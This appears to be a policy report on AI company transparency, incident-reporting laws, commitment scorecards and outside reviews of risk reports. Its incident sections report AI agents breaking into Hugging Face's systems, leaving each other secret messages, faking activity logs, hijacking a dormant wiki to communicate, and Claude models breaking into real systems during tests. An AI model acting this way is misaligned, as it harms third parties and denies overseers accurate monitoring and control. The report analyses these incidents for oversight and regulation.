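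The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains that the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney.

But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but it left out both figures in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators alone would probably not have lowered Meta's score so much more than Google's.

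Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not prepare a report for the index, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because a company would earn the points for publishing a test result in full even if the result was bad.

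### Flaw reports from outsiders

Many software companies already offer bug bounties, paying people who find a security hole and report it privately. The fourth White House commitment promises this kind of incentive.

A bounty for software bugs may not cover harmful model behavior. A researcher who finds a way to read other users' chats has found a fault that an engineer can reproduce and patch. But when a prompt gets the model to explain how to culture a pathogen, the software is running as designed. The prompt may work only 7 times in 20, and training the model to refuse it may leave a hundred rewordings that still work. One person can write all those rewordings in an afternoon, which makes it hard to set a price per flaw.

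Some companies have dealt with this by leaving model behaviour out of their bounties. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, from the bounty it opened in April 2023, and Google excluded them from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025. In 2024 Anthropic instead paid invited researchers for "universal" jailbreaks that work across many topics, and OpenAI has since run separate bounties for jailbreaks on biology. These narrower programmes can define success in advance, for instance as useful answers to eight of ten set questions, which makes it easier to set payments. They still leave out most bad behaviour, such as ranking CVs by race.

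Wan and colleagues judge that OpenAI discloses enough about an AI bug bounty, but that Anthropic does not. The indicator measures disclosure, so a company that doesn't meet it may still have a bounty.

Researchers also need to know when they may publish. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The EU Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially raise the risk. This limit of about six weeks leaves ample time to adjust a filter,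 but it may be barely enough to retrain a model.

The Code also bars legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account, as long as the evaluators:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- don't deliberately misuse confidential user data;
- don't deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- don't use their findings as threats;
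- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

This protection seems to cover only evaluators who were given access by the company. Someone who finds a flaw by chance through an ordinary account has a weaker claim to protection, although the problem they found may be more realistic.

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that organisations hired to evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

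### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. New York's deadlines take effect on 1 January 2027 under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

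| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if a critical safety incident | 72 hours, if a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
| Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | Same |
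| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

New York's 72 hours look much stricter than Europe's deadlines, but the condition in the table excludes most incidents. Both states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
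- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour.

The theft of a model's weights, if it hurt no one, would trigger the EU's five-day reporting deadline but, on a plain reading, no deadline in either state. Both state laws also require reports only on incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however capable a model below that threshold may be, though California encourages reports on those too.

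The reports due by these deadlines are also quite different. California's form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The EU's first report must also cover the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response, though the company can mark what it doesn't yet know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

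The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 5 November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

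In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions by the AI, most of which failed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, learned only the following week whose models were responsible. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

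The EU's five-day deadline runs from when OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement. That was between 9 and 21 July, so the deadline fell between 14 and 26 July. At the end of July, Fortune noted that key dates were still missing. The Code doesn't define awareness, so if an automated alert fired days before anyone read it, OpenAI could argue that the five days began only when someone did. The Code also doesn't define a "serious" breach, although an intrusion into another company's internal systems should qualify.

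It is harder to judge whether the incident had to be reported in California. Nobody reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage, so the only remaining ground is deception of the developer. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception to avoid monitoring. The agents were in an internal test, but it doesn't sound like one designed to produce deception. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies "to solve hard tasks".

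It remains unclear whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure. It is also unclear whether the main model, which OpenAI describes as an internal research model, was trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI considers it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any of the state laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside California's rules altogether. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that never became law, would have covered it.

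If the deception did qualify, OpenAI might have discovered it after discovering the intrusion. The table gives the latest possible deadlines, assuming OpenAI knew of the intrusion by 21 July and of the faked logs by 26 August.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest deadline, from the intrusion | Latest deadline, from the faked logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 5 days | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 26 July | No separate deadline |
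| California, 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 5 August | 10 September |
| New York, 72 hours, had it been in force | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident occurred | 24 July | 29 August |

New York has the best wording of the three because the reporting deadline starts running once a company knows the relevant facts, so the company can't delay it by putting off a formal decision.

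In another case, in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Without that date and the date OpenAI learned of the takeover, the public cannot tell whether the report was on time.

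A drafter could close most of these gaps by defining the event more simply and not requiring an injury:

A developer must report to the regulator within five days whenever one of its models gains access to a computer system without the owner's permission. This applies to unreleased models and models under test, however much computing power the developer used to train them. The five days begin when any employee or contractor knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect the model's involvement. For each event, the regulator must publish the dates when it happened, when the developer knew of it and when the developer reported it.

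This would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent that guesses the password of an abandoned test account. A regulator could allow a one-line report for those.

### What the number of reports can show

A count of reports mixes several things together. The expected number is roughly:

reports = *N* × *d* × *q* × *r*

The number of reports a company files is *N* × *d* × *q* × *r*, where *N* is the number of incidents, *d* the share that the company notices, *q* the share of those that meet the legal definition, and *r* the share of those that it reports. If a company has 100 incidents, notices 40% of them, finds that a quarter of those qualify, and reports them all, it files 10 reports. If the next year it has 80 incidents and notices 80% of them, while the other shares stay the same, it files 16. Reports have risen by 60% even though incidents have fallen by 20%.

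Small counts also vary by chance. A rise from four reports one year to nine the next doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become twice as dangerous. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, 13 reports would split at least that unevenly between two years about 27% of the time. Counts also depend on how much a company's agents are used. If they do four times as much work and cause twice as many incidents, the incident rate has halved.

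The definition of a single incident is partly a convention. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups many news articles about the Hugging Face intrusion under one entry, and all 17,600 actions in the intrusion count as one event. The EU Code lets a company's first report include similar incidents that occur within the reporting period. A regulator should therefore count incidents and victims separately from the documents about them.

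California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain the underlying reports through records requests, and that companies may have redacted even the copies that go to legislators and the governor. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but the total for 2026 could still be zero, mostly because of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

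Near misses, which could have become serious incidents but didn't, are probably more common than serious incidents and so give a regulator more to learn from. Under the Code, a company may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, and its incident reports must include any related pattern of near misses it has found. The same doubts about detection still apply to counts of near misses.

Delays in noticing and reporting incidents are more informative than incident totals. For each incident, a regulator could publish both delays and whether the company or an outsider noticed first. Hugging Face told the public about the July intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

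## Scoring companies on their commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, turning eight very different promises into numbers that can be compared. Their scores cover the full set of commitments, whereas a late incident report shows how a company handled one duty on one occasion. They published their rubric, their evidence and a reason for each mark, so readers can recalculate the scores, but some of the results don't match the published ones.

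### How the scoring worked

The eight commitments became 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the White House text. With 16 companies, that makes 480 judgements. For each indicator, a company gets one point if its public documents show that it did what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. Its overall score is its share of the 30 points.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and bug-bounty pages. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They also queried an AI search tool about each company and indicator, then read the documents it found. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Llama 3.3 for Meta. Two of the four authors scored everything separately, then all four discussed the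 disagreements and agreed on final scores.

They refined the criteria during scoring, partly in response to those disagreements. This is a normal way to build a rubric, but it means that some criteria took shape after the scorers had seen the evidence. Salesforce's table of marks exists in two versions. In one, Salesforce passes on internal red-teaming because it ran 19 exercises. In the other, which matches its published score, it gets no mark for them because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Five of the 30 marks differ, but the total only falls from 16 to 15.

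### One indicator, from the text to the score

Wang and colleagues turned the promise of a "robust insider threat detection program" into one of three indicators on weight security. To pass, a company must implement such a programme for its models or AI services.

| Company | Mark | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Its security standard includes an insider-risk programme |
| Meta | No | It stated an intention but gave no evidence of carrying it out |
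| IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce | No | They offer related services to customers but don't clearly say they protect their own models this way |
| Google, Microsoft | No | They describe no such programme for their own models |
| OpenAI | No | No evidence found |
| Palantir | Yes, by default | It is not a frontier developer, as far as the scorers know |

The other seven companies also got zero.

The criterion leaves out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, the parts of the phrase that set a standard. This is understandable, since an outsider can't judge either from a blog post. But Anthropic's point therefore shows only that the company says it has a programme, not how good the programme is.

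OpenAI's zero is also hard to interpret. The source listed beside it is an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". A company hiring an investigator is probably doing something about insider threats. But a news article can't earn a point under the rules, and a job opening wouldn't prove that a programme was running.

### The results, as of 2024

In the published version, Wang and colleagues give OpenAI the highest score, 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each score 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each score 37%, and Apple scores 13%. The mean is about 53%.

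These scores describe the companies in 2024 and are out of date as of December 2026. The companies have since replaced the leading models that the researchers examined, and the US institute whose agreements earned OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing information with government has a new name and a different role. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before it.

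Average scores differ between commitments, which the overall mean doesn't show. The averages in the table come from the longer version of the paper, which includes the appendices and has a slightly lower overall mean of 52.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Share of total score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 10% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| Weight security | 3 | 10% | 17% |
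| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 7% | 34% |
| Marking of audio and images | 4 | 13% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 13% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% | 35% |

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Microsoft hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about how AI might help with global problems, but the scorers wanted a more sustained effort.

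The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced AI. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The rubric explains part of this gap, because membership earned one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. But leaving out both indicators narrows the gap by only about three percentage points. A better explanation is that the commitments suited these companies. A company that trains frontier models has red-teaming to describe, while one that mostly sells software built on other companies' models may have little to report. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight who signed that September averaged 45%.

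### How far the scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers gave the same mark in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but two people who answer yes or no at random will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It compares the agreement that two scorers achieved with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

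*p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the scorers did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The paper doesn't report kappa or how often each scorer initially said yes, so the following is an estimate. If both said yes 53% of the time, in line with the final scores, they would agree by chance on 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50% of the marks. Kappa is then:

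(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

The scorers disagreed on 117 marks, or about seven per company, which matters when the differences between companies are small. Each mark is worth 3.3 points. In the worst case, the discussion settled these disagreements no better than a coin toss. If they were spread evenly across companies, each company's score would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the gap between two companies would have a standard deviation of about 6.4. The discussion was surely better than that. Still, the three-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means nothing, and I would not put much weight on the ten-point gap between OpenAI and Microsoft either. The 70-point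 gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

Agreement between scorers also doesn't guarantee that they held every company to the same standard. Google passed the test for reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's safety report discussed several safety challenges, but the company failed because the report didn't describe limitations comprehensively.

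### Duties that don't apply to a company

Marking has by far the highest average, 92%, partly because Wang and colleagues gave all four points by default to the half of the companies whose flagship models did not produce audio or images. The other eight companies averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The default points have a larger effect on individual companies. Four of Inflection's 11 points are defaults, and without the marking indicators its score falls from 37% to 27%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. A company that made only text could therefore have scored 17%, more than Apple, just by joining the consortium.

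Wang and colleagues applied such a default inconsistently to Palantir. In the appendix to the longer version, they give it all three points for weight security by default, because they don't believe it develops frontier models. But the text of both versions lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. This inconsistency explains why the published version has two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Before rounding, the averages differ by 6.25 points, which is how much the average for 16 companies changes when one company's score goes from 0 to 100%.

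Palantir's total also depends on these three points. The text gives 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30, but the ticks in the appendix table add up to 14, or 46.7%. With 11 points Palantir ties for eleventh place, and with 14 it is tenth, ahead of Cohere. A third method, dropping the indicators that don't apply, would give Palantir seven points out of 23, or 30%, and the other 15 companies an average of 18% for weight security.

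None of these figures depends on a new fact about Palantir. A rubric needs a separate "not applicable" mark, and the scorer should leave indicators with that mark out of both the points and the total. The case is also a reason to publish the working, since nobody could have traced the discrepancy from the averages alone.

Meta scored zero for weight security on its flagship model, Llama 3.3, although anyone could download that model's weights and the commitment covers only unreleased weights. The commitment still applied to Meta, because the company had to protect its models before release, but Llama 3.3 was the wrong model on which to assess it.

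### What equal weights assume

When every indicator counts equally, a commitment's share of the score depends on how many phrases the scorers took from it. Public reporting has seven indicators, so it counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights. Describing a model's appropriate uses earns one point, the same as protecting the model from theft, though few people would say it matters as much.

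Giving each commitment the same weight is just as easy to defend, and the longer version includes these averages too. With equal weights, the overall mean falls to 48%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google, 74% to 72%. Palantir's three disputed points would be worth 12.5 percentage points instead of ten.

A company's total score can hide large differences between areas. IBM came seventh with 53%, but it got only two of the 12 points for safety and security, compared with 14 of the 18 for public trust. Four of those 14 were default points for marking. A government choosing a company to handle sensitive models would care about the safety and security score, and a teacher looking for clear documentation would care about the public trust score.

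The right weights depend on which harms matter most and how much each practice reduces them. Wang and colleagues don't defend equal weights at length, but they released all the marks so that others could calculate different scores. Readers can at least test the ranking with a few reasonable alternatives, under which the top four companies stay ahead of the rest but change order among themselves.

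### Silence and inaction

A zero can mean that a company did nothing, did something but didn't disclose it, or published evidence that fell short of the criterion. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety test results, but scored zero for them, the same as a company that published nothing, because the results didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

How much a zero reveals depends on how readily a company that does the work would talk about it. Suppose that 60% of companies have an insider threat programme, and that one in ten of those describes it publicly. If a company is silent, the chance that it has a programme is:

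(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 57%

Silence has barely changed the estimate. If nine in ten of the companies with a programme described it, the same silence would lower the chance to 13%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why some indicators deserve more trust than others. Public reporting requires disclosure, so finding no report is nearly the same as finding a breach. A bug bounty also works only if outsiders know about it, which is why Wang and colleagues found the low scores there especially surprising. A zero is least informative for weight security, the commitment with the lowest average score.

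Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this, including that some companies may have kept commitments without showing it. They give three reasons for scoring public evidence anyway. The commitments were public and high-profile, and the companies had said they supported transparency. Using only companies' own publications is also fairer, because each company controls what the scorers see. Finally, at least one company met every indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their models' weights.

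The last argument is a good reason to ask companies to disclose more. It doesn't show that companies that don't disclose have poor security, though headlines about a 17% score for security can easily give the impression that they do.

Another method is to ask companies directly, as the journalist Melissa Heikkilä did for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024. She contacted the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or help for outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions, which is reassuring, but both methods relied on what companies chose to say about themselves.

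### Writing to the rubric

A company that knows the criteria can earn points by publishing the right statements. To pass on empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company must identify the team and document that it has adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion. Another company could gain 3.3 points by publishing a paragraph about its team's authority without giving the team any real authority.

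A company can also earn a point for one good deed despite other conduct that works against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory, to keep the minimum standard consistent. That rule is reasonable for a scorer who can't weigh a company's whole conduct, but a parent who reads "protects children: yes" will take it to mean something quite different.

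Wang and colleagues required evidence of implementation, so Meta got no credit for saying it intended to detect insider threats, and Apple got none for its plan to label AI-generated images. They also rejected some companies' self-assessments. Salesforce said its bug bounty fulfilled the fourth commitment, but it got no point because it didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

They defend yes-or-no marks on similar grounds, conceding that the marks lose information but arguing that narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion than a scale from one to ten. They are probably right, although the 117 disagreements show that considerable room for opinion remained. A rubric could also give a partial mark for a promise and a full mark for proof, which would distinguish Meta from the companies that said nothing.

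If a company publishes something true and useful to satisfy the rubric, the score has done some good. Even a score that is a poor measurement can help people start an argument with a company. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen (2024), who studied an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

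### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert judgement instead of a checklist. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the latest edition (July 2026). That edition has 37 indicators in six areas, and its grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0), according to the institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026).

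In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. The index also reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

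Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also the top three in Wang and colleagues' scores for 2024, though OpenAI led there. Anthropic's 80% in that study gives a very different impression from the C+ it got from the institute. The two assessments were a year and a half apart, and they used different tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether a document showed that a company had done a particular thing, while the institute's experts judged how good its practices were. On existential safety, which concerns catastrophic risks from AI itself, no company got better than a D+ and six got an F. The White House commitments barely cover that subject.

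The experts could also consider evidence that Wang and colleagues excluded. Krishan reports that the experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a link, first reported by *The Washington Post*, to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how its system had been used. News coverage lets scorers consider reports they would miss if they accepted only companies' own publications, but they have to decide which reports to believe and will find more about famous companies.

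The three companies rank in the same order whether the six areas are weighted equally or by their number of indicators. A simple average of the area grades gives Anthropic 2.55, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.95, while weighting by indicators gives 2.68, 2.19 and 2.10. Both sets are close to the published scores, given that the area grades are rounded. On existential safety alone, however, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+.

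The Seoul commitments of 2024 are harder to compare because only nine of their 16 signatories also signed the White House commitments. The others include Mistral, Samsung and xAI. Anthropic tracks its Seoul commitments, along with its other voluntary commitments, on a web page that matches each one to what the company says it has done. Wang and colleagues praise the page and recommend that other companies publish similar ones, but they add that it doesn't show whether Anthropic meets their standard.

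| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Anthropic's tracking page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | White House commitments | Safety practices in six areas | All its voluntary commitments, including Seoul |
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Indicators | 30, yes or no | 37, behind letter grades | The commitments themselves |
| Evidence | Companies' publications up to the end of 2024 | Includes survey answers | The company's own account |
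| Judges | Two researchers, then all four authors | Seven outside experts | The company |
| Weights | Equal for each indicator | Six area grades combined into one | None |
| Top result | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ | No score |

The main new promise at Seoul, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, suits a yes-or-no indicator unusually well. It specifies a document and a deadline, so two scorers should rarely disagree. But a yes wouldn't show whether the framework was any good. The institute's index grades frameworks separately, and the highest grade was a B−, while Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, got an F.

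A company can also weaken its framework after receiving credit for it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All four would still get credit on an indicator that measures only whether a company has published a framework. To catch the change, a scorer has to compare the new text with a saved copy of the old one.

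## Verifying compliance and responding to a breach

Comparing a company's old safety framework with its new one can show that the company weakened its promise, but not whether it had been keeping that promise. Checking that requires evidence from inside the company. The table ranks the main kinds of check from weakest to strongest by how much of this evidence the checker sees and how much the company can withhold.

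| Who checks | What they see | What the company controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything | The whole account | Risk reports |
| An outside reader | Public documents | What it publishes | Public scorecards |
| A reviewer with confidential access | Whatever the agreement covers | The terms of access, often including redactions | Reviews of unpublished risk reports |
| An auditor | What it needs to judge the company against a set standard | Usually the choice of auditor | Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 |
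| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Little, apart from going to court | The EU's AI Office |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The stronger checks often start from the company's own statement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning model behaviour the developer did not intend, that bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and another is that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is hardly an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

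A reader of the public version can check whether the claims support the conclusion and whether they contradict the company's other documents. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI came from this kind of check. But Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, and a reader can't tell how much the missing parts matter.

METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, saw the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

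METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Saying only that METR agreed would greatly overstate its support, because its main reason for agreeing may not apply to the next model.

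The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't judge how much weaker without those examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. An unused veto still matters, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly before, though. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been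 less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### More access, less published evidence

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

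METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but outsiders have to take much of that judgement on trust.

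Redactions needn't be so extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A public statement can also be accurate but leave the wrong impression. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In public, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate only just under a doubling and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated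 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which no outside reader could have worked out from the public text.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

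A company preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can find problems before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the last of its four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

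That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents out of four supports a detection rate of only 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%, by the formula for planted security tests. The evidence is even weaker because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner and may have looked alike.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor needs a standard to judge the company against, and nobody has one for the largest risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly evaluator.

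This is a strong argument against auditing a claim such as "the risk is low", but a weaker one against auditing procedural duties. An auditor can already check whether a company reviewed access to its model weights in the last six months, or whether an outside test finished before release. Audits of such duties can start now, as long as nobody presents a clean audit as proof that the model is safe.

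A company can't simply refuse a regulator, as it can others who check its compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If these aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

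### Breaking a voluntary pledge

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge mainly risks its reputation. That risk deters breaches only if someone notices them and customers care, and most users of a chatbot have no way of knowing whether its maker guards the model's weights well.

A hospital or government department that buys a model can make a company's pledge enforceable by writing it into the contract, along with a right to see test reports and to leave if the company stops complying. Usually only the buyer can enforce such a clause, so it gives the public little direct protection.

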